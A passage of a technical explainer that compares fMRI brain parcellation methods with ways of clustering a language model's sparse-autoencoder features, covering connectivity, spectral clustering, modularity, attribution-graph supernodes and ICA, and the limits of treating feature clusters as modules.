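# Lessons from disputes over fMRI brain parcellation for clustering neural network features

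## What are a brain parcellation and a feature cluster?

A brain parcellation divides the brain, or only its outer layer, the cerebral cortex, into regions that researchers treat as single units. Each region is called a parcel, and a parcellation published for reuse is called an atlas. Anatomists drew the first parcellations by studying slices of dead brain tissue under a microscope. Many newer ones are based on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen across the living brain. An algorithm then groups locations with similar signals.

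Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks compute and how, decompose a language model's internal activity into thousands of components called features. A feature cluster is a group of features that tend to be active together. Researchers find these clusters with algorithms that brain mappers also use.

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped the features of a small Google model in this way and reported that those for mathematics and code form a "lobe", like the functional lobes seen in fMRI. They call the analogy playful and do not mean it to be precise. Still, neuroscientists have argued for years over how to show that a region on an fMRI map is real. Much of that argument concerns clustering and statistics more than biology, so parts of it may apply to models too.

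### What fMRI measures

An MRI scanner's magnet aligns hydrogen nuclei in the body, a radio pulse tips them out of alignment, and the scanner records a signal that fades as the nuclei fall out of step with one another. Haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen distorts the magnetic field and makes the signal fade faster. When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, blood flow to the patch usually rises by more than its oxygen use. This lowers the concentration of oxygen-poor haemoglobin, and the image becomes slightly brighter there a few seconds later. The review *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* traces this blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal to work on animal brains that Ogawa and colleagues reported in 1990.

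The image consists of voxels, small cubes of tissue that are the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* reports that one voxel contains a million or so brain cells, though the number depends on the voxel's size. A common size is three millimetres a side, or 27 cubic millimetres. At 100,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, the average in *Both k-core percolation and directed graph analysis revealed succession and transition*, such a voxel holds about 2.7 million neurons. *Resting fMRI functional connectivity reflects fluctuations in inhibitory interneuron activity* found that, in macaques, some neurons in a voxel fire more when the fMRI signal rises and others fire less. The cells it could most clearly identify as inhibitory all fired more when the signal rose, while the rest split about evenly between the two responses.

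So the signal is a proxy, and how good a proxy it is remains unsettled. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) reported in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* that in about 40% of voxels with a significant signal change during a task, oxygen metabolism changed in the opposite direction. That figure is disputed because estimates of oxygen metabolism vary so much from person to person that the direction of the change is uncertain in most of those voxels.

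### Functional connectivity

Functional connectivity is the correlation over time between the fMRI signals of two places in the brain. A large and influential dataset shows what goes into it. Yeo, Krienen and colleagues (2011), in *The organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity*, scanned 1,000 young adults who lay still with their eyes open and had no task to do. The scanner took an image of the whole brain every three seconds, 124 images to a run, and the researchers dropped the first four. Each voxel therefore yields a series of 120 numbers per run. For two places with series $a_t$ and $b_t$ and averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, the functional connectivity is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

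$$r_{ab} = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(b_t-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_t-\bar b)^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1 and is near 1 when the two signals rise and fall together, whatever the size of their swings.

Researchers clean the signals first. Yeo and colleagues removed slow drifts, traces of head movement and the average signal of the whole brain, all of which can make distant places look connected when they are not. They also blurred the data over the cortical surface with a six-millimetre filter to reduce noise. The blurring also makes neighbouring points resemble each other more.

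How researchers compute fMRI connectivity depends on their purpose. *Static and Dynamic Resting‐State fMRI Connectivity Show Frequency‐Resolved Associations With Intracranial EEG* compared fMRI with recordings from electrodes inside the skull, so it shifted the fMRI series by six seconds to allow for the delay between neural activity and the blood response. It computed one correlation over the full recording, then a series of correlations in overlapping two-minute windows to follow changes over time.

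Yeo and colleagues use "connectivity" in the neuroscientist Karl Friston's sense of "temporal correlations between remote neurophysiological events", which leaves the causal relation open. Activity in two places in the brain may correlate because nerve fibres join them, because both receive input from a third, or because of what the person was doing shortly before the scan.

### From connectivity profiles to parcels

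A correlation describes one pair of places, so to sort thousands of places into groups, researchers often compare connectivity profiles. A place's profile is the list of its correlations with many other places. Yeo and colleagues first projected the voxel signals onto a computer model of the cortical surface with 18,715 points, or vertices. They correlated each vertex's signal with the signals of 1,175 reference vertices spaced about 16 millimetres apart across the cortex. In each person's table of correlations, they set the strongest 10% to one and the rest to zero. They then averaged the tables over 500 people and, as a check, did the same separately for the other 500.

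Each vertex is now a point in a space of 1,175 dimensions, and vertices with similar profiles lie in similar directions. The clustering algorithm started by assigning vertices to groups at random, then repeatedly reassigned them to increase the agreement among the profiles in each group. Two vertices end up together if they correlate with the same other places, even if they are far apart or correlate only weakly with each other. The researchers published one solution with 7 groups and one with 17, and did not claim that either number is the correct one.

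These groups are networks, which differ from areas. A cortical area in the classical sense is one continuous patch with its own function, cell structure and connections. In sensory and motor cortex, it often also has its own map of the body or the visual field. *Local-Global Parcellation of the Human Cerebral Cortex from Intrinsic Functional Connectivity MRI* (Schaefer, Kong and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate of 300 to 400 such areas in the human cortex. A network is a set of regions, often far apart, whose signals rise and fall together. For example, a region behind the middle of the forehead and another deep towards the back of the head both belong to the default network, which is typically more active at rest than during demanding tasks. An algorithm that compares only profiles will put the two in one group. *Parcellating cerebral cortex* adds that a single area may belong to several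 partly overlapping networks.

Researchers have to build continuity into a clustering method to get continuous parcels. Schaefer and colleagues did this with a three-term score. The first term rewards putting places with similar signals in the same parcel. The second penalises giving neighbouring places different labels, but the penalty shrinks towards zero where connectivity changes abruptly between them, which favours borders there. The third keeps the members of a parcel close to its centre, because strong long-range correlations would otherwise scatter many parcels across the cortex. Too much weight on the third term would produce implausibly round parcels, so the procedure starts with a heavy weight and then reduces it, reaching zero for almost all parcels. The group used data from 1,489 people to produce maps with 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 parcels. Atlases of the human brain most often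 have between 100 and 400 regions, though some have as many as 5,000, according to Constable (2026), in *Structure–function relationships across scales*.

Boundary mapping instead finds the borders first and defines parcels as the areas between them. *Long-term neural and physiological phenotyping of a single human* applied it to many scans of one person. For every vertex, the researchers mapped its correlations with the rest of the brain. They measured how quickly these maps change from one vertex to the next, and used an image-processing method, the watershed transform, to trace the ridges where the change is steepest. They averaged all the traces into a boundary map, which shows how often each vertex fell on an edge. A second watershed pass grew parcels outward from the low points of that map. The researchers then merged neighbours separated by only a weak border, removed the quarter of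 the surface with the highest boundary values and discarded parcels of fewer than 20 vertices (about 40 square millimetres), which left 616 parcels.

Boundary mapping and clustering can disagree about the same stretch of cortex. Schaefer and colleagues point out that boundary mapping detects the border between areas 3 and 4, which separates the cortex for touch from the cortex for movement, while two earlier clustering parcellations miss it. Clustering aims directly at parcels whose members have similar signals. This suits the other common use of an atlas, which is to reduce the data by replacing thousands of voxels with a few hundred parcel averages. That use only requires the members of a parcel to be alike, whereas a claim about anatomy also requires borders that exist regardless of who draws the map.

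### Two clustering algorithms

Brain mappers and interpretability researchers both rely on a few standard clustering algorithms. The simplest is k-means. The user picks the number of groups, $k$, and the algorithm places $k$ centres among the points, usually at random. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the points assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Each round reduces, or at least does not increase, the total squared distance from the points to their centres:

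$$\sum_{i} \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is a point and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre of its group. Different random starts can produce different groupings, so people run the algorithm several times and keep the run with the smallest total. Yeo and colleagues used a method related to k-means that compares the directions of points and ignores their lengths.

k-means needs points with coordinates and does best with compact, roundish groups. Spectral clustering needs only a similarity score for each pair of items. It goes as follows:

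1. Put the similarity scores in a square table $A$, where $A_{ij}$ says how strong the link between items $i$ and $j$ is.
2. Add up each item's links, put the totals on the diagonal of a second table $D$, and form $L = D - A$, the graph Laplacian. (Most software uses a rescaled version.)
3. Compute the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each is a list with one number per item, and strongly linked items get similar numbers.
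4. Use those $k$ numbers as the new coordinates of each item, and run k-means on them.

Suppose there are four items, two about chess and two about cooking, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between the pairs. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector has the same value for all four items, so it doesn't separate them. The next eigenvalue is 0.4, with eigenvector (1, 1, −1, −1), which puts the chess items on one side and the cooking items on the other. The remaining two eigenvalues are both 2.2, and the wide gap between 0.4 and 2.2 suggests two groups. If all the similarities were 1 instead, the eigenvalues would be 0, 4, 4 and 4, and no split would be better than another, but a user who asked for two groups would still get two.

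### Activations, autoencoders and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has an activation vector, a long list of numbers that the next layer modifies. In Gemma-2-2b, the model that Li and colleagues studied, this vector has 2,304 entries. Single entries rarely have a clear meaning. A common explanation is that the model represents many more concepts than the vector has entries, so it has to spread each concept over many entries.

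A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that researchers train to take these vectors apart. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of strengths $f$, most of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction in activation space, and $b$ is a constant offset. Each entry in this dictionary is a feature, with decoder direction $d_i$ and strength $f_i$ on the given token. A feature "fires" when its strength is above zero or some small cut-off. Researchers usually read passages on which a feature fires strongly to find out what it stands for.

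Training adjusts encoder and decoder together to make a loss as small as possible. Li and colleagues give its general form as

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the number of features that fire, since $\lVert f \rVert_0$ counts the nonzero entries of $f$. A larger $\lambda$ leads to fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. Because the count changes in jumps, gradient descent can't minimize it directly, so training uses a workaround or a smoother substitute. For their main analysis of clusters, Li and colleagues used an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b that has about 16,000 features, of which 41 fire on an average token.

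Clustering features means sorting the dictionary into groups, which requires a measure of how alike two features are. Two obvious measures are geometric similarity, the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions, and co-activation, the tendency of two features to fire on the same token or in the same stretch of text. A feature's co-activation profile is its co-activation with every other feature. Li and colleagues formed their lobes by spectral clustering, using co-activation within blocks of 256 tokens. A feature cluster is only the output of such a procedure. It counts as a module if there is evidence that its members work as a unit in the model's computation.

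### Where the two correspond and where they differ

| Brain imaging | Language model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Voxel or vertex | Feature | A voxel pools millions of neurons; a feature is supposed to stand for one thing |
| fMRI signal over time | Strength of a feature over successive tokens | The fMRI signal drifts over seconds; a feature is at zero on most tokens |
| Connectivity profile | Co-activation profile | Co-activation depends on the window: one token, a paragraph, a document |
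| Person | Trained model | People differ in anatomy and history; two models may differ only in their random starting values |
| Task in the scanner, or rest | Prompt distribution, the mix of text that goes through the model | A model has no resting state, because without input it has no activations |
| Parcel or network | Feature cluster | Only the brain has a surface on which a group can form a continuous patch |

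Scanner operators fix the grid of voxels before any analysis, whereas features exist only once somebody has trained an SAE. Which features come out depends on the size of the dictionary, $\lambda$, the training text and the random starting values. Li and colleagues list the assumptions behind the method: the model computes many features, each is a single direction, they combine by addition, and few are active at once. An SAE returns a full dictionary even where these assumptions fail. The same paper cites work in which several SAE features together seem to reconstruct one feature with more than one dimension, and other work that breaks SAE features down into smaller ones. A cluster could therefore consist of pieces of a single feature that the SAE has split, a possibility with no close parallel among voxels.

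Features also have no predefined location. A vertex's neighbours on the cortex are fixed before anyone measures its signal. A feature has a decoder direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, where one can measure the angle between any two directions, but there is no surface on which features sit next to each other. Boundary mapping needs such a surface, so it cannot be applied to features, and the contrast between a continuous area and a scattered network has no direct counterpart. When Li and colleagues write of "spatial" structure, they mean the arrangement of decoder directions, which is a result of training. The flat pictures of feature clusters in such papers are two-dimensional projections of that space.

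The third difference is that researchers can get more data, with less noise, from a model than from a brain. Yeo and colleagues had, on average, about ten minutes of scanning per person. Li and colleagues put 50,000 documents through their model to count co-activations, and could have used many more. The same text gives the same activations each time, apart from rounding, and there is no head movement to distort them. Researchers can also train a new SAE or a new model, and the two are easy to confuse. A new SAE on the same model resembles a fresh analysis of the same brain. A new model trained from new random starting values is closer to a second person, and for a large model this costs far more.

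Most importantly, researchers can intervene in the model by setting chosen features to zero while it runs (ablation) and recording how the output changes. The nearest equivalents in humans are injuries, strokes and tumours, whose extent experimenters do not control, and surgery on awake patients, during which electrodes can temporarily disrupt small sites in the brain. Constable writes that these surgical studies link brain and behaviour directly but are necessarily limited in scope.

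## How do researchers group a language model's features?

A clustering algorithm needs a measure of how similar two features are, and a sparse autoencoder doesn't determine which measure to use. Two features can point in similar directions, fire on the same text, respond to similar words or push the model towards the same output. Researchers have grouped features by each of these kinds of similarity, so the clusters of related features in one paper may be quite different from those in another.

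### Lobes of features that fire together

Li and colleagues looked for structure at three scales, which they named atom, brain and galaxy. The lobes belong to the brain scale. A lobe is a group of features that tend to fire within the same document. Li and colleagues formed the lobes without using the decoder directions, because they wanted to ask afterwards whether features that fire together also point the same way. They proceeded as follows:

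1. They ran 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large public text collection, through Gemma-2-2b. They took at most 1,024 tokens from each document and cut them into blocks of 256.
2. For every block, they listed the features of the layer-12 SAE that fired, counting only strengths above 1.
3. For every pair of features, they counted the blocks in which both fired and turned the counts into a similarity score.
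4. They gave the table of scores to a standard spectral clustering program and asked for two groups, then for three.

The long block was chosen deliberately as a coarse "time resolution", and it affects which features can form a lobe. A feature for semicolons and a feature for the word "return" may never fire on the same token, but they will fire in many of the same blocks because computer programs contain both. The score therefore reflects the kind of text a feature appears in more than which features work together on a given word.

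With two groups, the features split into roughly equal halves, one active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three groups, the main change is that the English half divides. One part is active on short messages and dialogue, such as chat logs and parliamentary debates, and the other mostly on long scientific papers.

Li and colleagues named the lobes after running 10,000 documents through the model in a further pass. The documents came from the Pile, which records which part of the collection each one belongs to. For each block, the researchers noted which lobe had the largest share of its features firing, then counted how often each lobe ranked first for each document type. A lobe ranks first however narrow the margin, so the counts show which lobe most often ranks first for each type but not by how much. They also don't show what the features in a lobe do.

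### Scoring a pair of features

Li and colleagues compared five similarity scores. All of them start from the same four counts. For features A and B, let $m_{11}$ be the number of blocks in which both fire, $m_{10}$ the number in which only A fires, $m_{01}$ the number in which only B fires, and $m_{00}$ the number in which neither does. Four of the scores are:

$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}$$

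$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{m_{11}}{m_{11}+m_{10}+m_{01}}$$

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{m_{11}}{\min(m_{11}+m_{10},\; m_{11}+m_{01})}$$

$$\text{simple matching} = \frac{m_{11}+m_{00}}{m_{11}+m_{10}+m_{01}+m_{00}}$$

The fifth, the Dice score, is $2m_{11}/(2m_{11}+m_{10}+m_{01})$. It always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard.

Suppose feature A fires in 100 of 1,000 blocks, feature B fires in 80, and both fire in 40. Then $m_{11}=40$, $m_{10}=60$, $m_{01}=40$ and $m_{00}=860$. The top row of the table gives the scores for this pair. The other rows keep the same totals for A and B but change how often they fire together. If the two features were independent, they would fire together in about 8 blocks.

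| Blocks in which both fire | Phi | Jaccard | Dice | Overlap | Simple matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 8 (chance) | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 0 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 |

Simple matching stays high even when two features never fire together, because it counts blocks where neither fires as agreement. Most features are inactive most of the time, so these blocks dominate the score. Two rare features that each fire in 10 blocks, but never in the same one, score 0.98, which is higher than the score for the pair above that shares 40 blocks. A clustering based on this score can group features merely because they are rare.

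The overlap coefficient has a different weakness, which is that it links rare features to any feature that is active nearly everywhere. If B fires in only 5 blocks and A happens to fire in all of those and 495 others, overlap is 1.00, while Jaccard is 0.01 and phi is 0.07. The same property can be useful for finding a narrow feature that fires only where a broad one does.

Phi is the only one of the five measures that is always zero when two features fire together as often as chance predicts, however often each one fires. It is also the Pearson correlation between two series of zeros and ones, so it is the closest counterpart of functional connectivity. Its maximum depends on how often each feature fires, so the example pair could reach at most 0.88, even if B fired only where A did.

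All five scores produced a code-and-mathematics lobe, so that finding does not depend on which of them was used. The lobes produced with phi best matched the decoder directions. Li and colleagues also tested this match against shuffled labels and random directions.

### Graphs of features

Researchers can cluster features using a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. They make each feature a node, draw edges only between the most similar pairs, and look for communities, which are groups with many edges inside them and few between them.

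*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) used this approach to inspect preference data, which consists of pairs of responses marked as chosen or rejected. Developers train models on these pairs to shape their behaviour, and Bhalla and colleagues wanted to know before training what a model would learn from a dataset. An SAE may split one behaviour into several features, which made single features too narrow for this purpose, so they clustered the roughly 65,000 features of an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B.

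Their similarity score was normalised mutual information. Mutual information measures how much one learns about whether feature $h$ fired on a text sample from knowing whether feature $g$ did:

$$\mathrm{MI}(g,h) = H_g + H_h - H_{gh}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. $H_g$ and $H_h$ are the entropies of the two features separately, and $H_{gh}$ is their joint entropy. The entropy of a set of outcomes with probabilities $p_k$ is $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. A single feature has two outcomes, firing or not firing, and a pair has four. Mutual information is zero if the features are independent, and dividing it by $\sqrt{H_g H_h}$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The pair that shares 40 blocks scores 0.16.

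Mutual information doesn't distinguish positive from negative associations, so two features that are active together less often than chance would predict also score above zero. In the example, the score would be 0.03 if the two features were never active together. The effect is small when features are sparse. *ISBC* (2026), which clusters the binary codes it derives from several text-embedding models, avoids it by leaving negative associations out of the clustering.

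Bhalla and colleagues kept the top one per cent of pairs. For 65,000 features, this gives a graph with about 21 million edges, connecting each feature to about 650 others on average. They ran the Leiden algorithm on the graph and discarded communities of fewer than four features, which left 814 clusters. Features outside these 814 clusters were left unassigned, whereas spectral clustering would have assigned every feature to a cluster.

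The researchers used these clusters to predict how preference training would change the model. For each cluster, they measured how much more its features fired on chosen than on rejected responses, then compared that difference with the change in the model's own responses after training. The prediction accounted for 90% of the variation between clusters ($R^2 = 0.9$). This is good evidence that the clusters summarize the data usefully, but weaker evidence that they are units inside the model, since another grouping of features that rise and fall together might predict the change just as well.

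### Modularity and the Leiden algorithm

Leiden searches for the division of a graph that maximises some score, most often modularity. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, describes modularity as the number of edges that fall within groups minus the number expected if edges were placed at random, up to a constant factor. A common way to write it is

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \gamma\left(\frac{K_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

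where $m$ is the number of edges in the graph, $L_c$ the number with both ends in group $c$, and $K_c$ the total number of edge-ends attached to members of $c$. The first fraction is the share of edges inside the group. The squared term is the share one would expect if somebody rewired the graph at random but left every node with as many edges as before. The resolution parameter $\gamma$ is 1 in Newman's definition. If edges have weights, sums of weights replace the counts.

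Suppose three chess features are all linked to one another, three cooking features are too, and one edge joins the two sets. There are 7 edges. Each set contains 3 of them and has 7 edge-ends, so with $\gamma = 1$, splitting chess from cooking scores $2\times(3/7 - 1/4) = 0.36$. Putting all six features in one group scores 0, and leaving each on its own scores −0.17. If the user lowers $\gamma$ below about 0.29, the single group scores higher than the split. Higher values of $\gamma$ favour more and smaller groups.

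Maximising modularity exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every large graph. Louvain, an older method, approximates the maximum. Each node starts in its own group, and the algorithm moves one node at a time to whichever neighbouring group raises modularity most. When no move raises it further, the algorithm collapses each group into a single node and repeats the process on the smaller graph.

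In *From Louvain to Leiden*, Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) found a flaw in Louvain. A node may be the only bridge between two halves of its group. If Louvain moves that node to another group, the halves stay together although no edge inside the group joins them, and Louvain can't separate them after the collapse. In their experiments, up to 16% of Louvain's communities were disconnected in this way, and up to 25% were badly connected. Leiden adds a step before the collapse. Within each group, it starts again from single nodes and merges only those with strong enough links to the rest of the group, choosing among the possible mergers partly at random. Traag and colleagues proved that every community Leiden returns is connected, so a chain of edges joins any two features in a cluster, although those two features may never fire together.

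Leiden does not fix faults in the score it optimizes. Modularity can merge small, distinct communities into larger ones, a problem known as the resolution limit. Traag and colleagues mention an alternative score without this problem, the Constant Potts Model. In that model, $\gamma$ sets the minimum share of its possible internal edges that a community should have. Bhalla and colleagues do not give the score or the value of $\gamma$ when they describe their clustering step, so the number 814 is hard to interpret. *ISBC* reports using modularity with $\gamma = 1$ and finds that its community boundaries depend on the resolution.

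Newman argues that searching for high modularity has an advantage over older ways of dividing a graph because it can leave the whole graph in one group. The older methods were designed for jobs such as sharing tasks among processors, where the user needs a division whether or not a natural one exists. In practice this safeguard is weak, because graphs with purely random edges can also have high modularity, as Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004) showed in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*. Chance makes some patches denser than others, and an algorithm choosing among an enormous number of divisions will find one that exploits them. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, define a graph's modularity as the maximum over all divisions, which can never fall below zero. A high value therefore means little unless it is compared with the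 scores of similar random graphs.

### Features with similar surroundings

Two features can respond to the same kind of pattern but never activate in the same document, as when one responds to quotation marks in French text and the other to quotation marks in German text. Co-occurrence scores miss this similarity. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) tried to detect such similarities by building a graph for each feature, with tokens as the nodes.

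The researchers took 2,048 features from an SAE for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and ran about 79,000 tokens of artificial text through it, including code, URLs, e-mail headers and passages in five languages. For each feature, they made a graph of the 30 tokens that appeared most often near its strong activations, linking tokens that occurred together at least three times. They then replaced each token with a number based on how often it occurred with the others. In three rounds, they updated each number to a weighted average of its neighbours' numbers. Two features count as similar if their graphs end up with similar collections of numbers, so features with similar patterns of links can match even if their tokens are completely different. Finally, they reduced the similarities to two dimensions and ran k-means with ten clusters.

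To judge the clusters, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues labelled each feature by the main type of its tokens (symbols, letters, digits or mixed) and computed purity, the share of features whose label matches the majority in their cluster. The token graphs reached 0.760, clustering by decoder direction reached 0.754, and comparing lists of frequent tokens reached 0.854. They stress that some token-graph clusters had a majority of letter features, while none of the decoder clusters did. That result also weakens the comparison of overall purity. If symbol features form the majority in every decoder cluster, as the figures suggest, then 0.754 is just their share of the sample. Putting every feature in a single cluster would have scored the same, and the token graphs scored only slightly higher. The labels also cover only the type of character, so they can't show whether the method finds the deeper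 patterns it was designed to find.

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) cluster prompts instead of features. They group prompts that produce similar activations, then test which features are unusually active in each group. This gives a list of marker features for each group, such as a group of Spanish prompts. One feature can mark several groups, and a group's markers need not resemble each other.

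### Supernodes in attribution graphs

All of these clusterings summarise behaviour over many texts. Researchers who trace how a model reaches one particular answer also group features, but only for that prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that most of this work follows. Its features come from a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the output of the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) from their input instead of reconstructing a vector. MLPs are the parts of the model that process each token's vector separately.

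In an attribution graph, the nodes include the features active at each token of the prompt. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight $a_s w_{s\to t}$, which is the activation of $s$ times the strength of its connection to $t$. Pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so the researchers merge related nodes by hand into supernodes.

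In one of their prompts, the model has to complete the acronym of a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to the word "digital", in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features, so the researchers group them into one supernode. On other prompts the differences between the three might matter, and then the grouping would be wrong.

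Ameisen and colleagues had no single rule for grouping features into supernodes. They used the contexts in which features fire, their effect on the output or their edges in the graph, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. They generally wanted members to promote one another and to affect later features in the same direction. The groups can be loose, as in a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, where one supernode holds features for the name "Michael", features for other celebrities, and a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Jordan. They also tried clustering features automatically by decoder direction and by edges, and found neither sufficient.

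This leaves a lot to the researcher's judgement. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, limited the risk by fixing their groupings before they measured the effect of any intervention. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers suppressed the supernode for Texas and activated features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This strongly supports the grouping on this prompt. They also report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

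Several groups have since automated the step. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, worked with neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They give each neuron two profiles per prompt: how much each input token contributed to its activation, and how much it contributed to each likely output token. Let $a$ be the cosine similarity of two neurons' input profiles and $c$ that of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. Their similarity on that prompt is the harmonic mean

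$$s = \frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

which is high only if both parts are. With $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$, the harmonic mean is 0.18, where an ordinary average would be 0.5. Arora and colleagues chose it because they often saw neurons that respond to the same input but push the output in opposite ways, and a cluster that mixes the two can't be used to steer the model. They average $s$ over all prompts in which both neurons appear and apply spectral clustering, with the number of clusters chosen by hand.

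On questions about state capitals, only 0.1% of the pairs within 16 clusters had fully opposed effects, compared with 14.4% for k-means on the raw profiles. Part of that difference follows from the method, because its similarity score gives opposed pairs no similarity. The clusters are also poorly separated. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, compares how close items are to their own cluster and to the nearest other one. It was 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64, so many neurons lie about as close to a neighbouring cluster as to their own.

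*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives short descriptions of the features to another language model instead of using a numerical score. That model groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches and then revises the result. Its instructions are to leave weak or noisy features ungrouped, and to separate features that represent a concept from those that make the model being studied say or avoid the word. According to the paper's abstract, this method produced a supernode, or group of features, for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. The method depends on how accurate the descriptions are.

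Researchers can also group features by fixed rules. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) runs a few extra prompts about the relevant concepts and names each feature after the token on which it activates most strongly or the token it seems to promote. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

### Components borrowed from fMRI

Some researchers have applied fMRI methods to language models directly. The one they use most is independent component analysis (ICA). The textbook case is a room with several people talking and several microphones, each recording a different mixture of the voices. ICA tries to recover the voices from the recordings alone. In symbols,

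$$X = AS$$

where $X$ holds the recorded signals, $S$ the unknown sources, and $A$ the weights that say how strongly each source enters each recording. Many different pairs of $A$ and $S$ give the same $X$, so ICA looks for sources that are as statistically independent as possible. Sums of independent signals tend towards a bell curve, and the usual algorithm, FastICA, therefore searches for combinations of the recordings whose values are as far from a bell curve as possible.

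Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, treated the outputs of a model's MLPs like fMRI signals, with one series of values per neuron over the tokens of a text. They split these signals into components, each with a weight for every neuron. For each component, they dropped the neurons with small weights and called the rest a functional network. A neuron can belong to several networks or to none.

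They then tested whether the same networks recur in other texts. They took 100 texts from each of four sources (news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code) and ran ICA on pooled texts to extract ten template networks. Next, they ran ICA separately on each of 100 further texts per source. A network matched a template if the neurons they shared made up more than 20% of all the neurons in the two combined. For example, two networks of 100 neurons each would match if they shared 34. The researchers justify this threshold by saying that such networks look reasonably similar to the eye.

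Across all templates and text types, GPT-2 had 2,716 matches, the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B had 648, and the six-billion-parameter ChatGLM3-6B had 19. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their processing more finely, so that ten components per text are too few. The templates may also describe the larger models poorly. The counts fit both explanations, and the three models come from different developers, so they differ in more than size. The GPT-2 result is also hard to interpret, because one template had 208 matches in 100 encyclopedia articles, so at least one article must have had several components that matched it. Neurons with large outputs on almost any text could produce such overlaps without forming a meaningful network.

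Later work that takes this approach uses canonical ICA, a variant from brain imaging. As *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) explains, it finds the networks in $S$ instead of $A$. ICA's independence assumption applies to $S$, so this spatial version requires networks to be independent in which neurons they contain, rather than in when they are active, as ordinary ICA does. *FNF* (2026) uses the spatial version to find networks that differ between model families and can therefore serve as a fingerprint of a model's origin.

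*Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models* (2024) requires sparsity instead of independence. It learns a set of typical time courses and describes each neuron's activity with a few of them, much as an SAE describes an activation vector with a few features. It then uses the time courses to predict fMRI signals and groups neurons by the brain networks they correspond to.

### What each method takes a group to be

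These methods make four assumptions about what the features in a group have in common. For each assumption, the last column of the table gives pairs of features that a method could group together even though they differ in other ways.

| What members share | How researchers measure it | Pairs it could join |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Cosine of decoder directions | Features for "Monday" and "Tuesday", which seldom fire on the same token |
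| Joint firing | Phi and the other co-occurrence scores, mutual information, ICA | Features for semicolons and for "return", which share documents but have different jobs |
| Context | Token graphs, written descriptions, probe prompts | A feature that promotes a word and one that suppresses it |
| Effect | Edges in an attribution graph, input and output profiles | The three "digital" features, alike on one prompt and perhaps not on the next |

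The assumptions overlap in practice. Li and colleagues found that features with similar decoder directions also tend to have higher phi, though the link is weaker in the model's first layer than in layer 12. But Arora and colleagues saw neurons that were active in similar contexts and had opposite effects. Joint firing, like functional connectivity, does not show why the members are active together. Of the four, only shared effect is direct evidence of whether a cluster is a module, and so far researchers have mostly measured it on narrow sets of prompts.

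## How can a brain parcellation be tested for real boundaries?

A clustering algorithm returns parcels even where there are no borders. The parcels usually look convincing because nearby places on the cortex tend to have similar signals, even within a patch drawn at random. To show that a border is real, researchers need evidence that two places on opposite sides of it differ more than their distance alone would predict.

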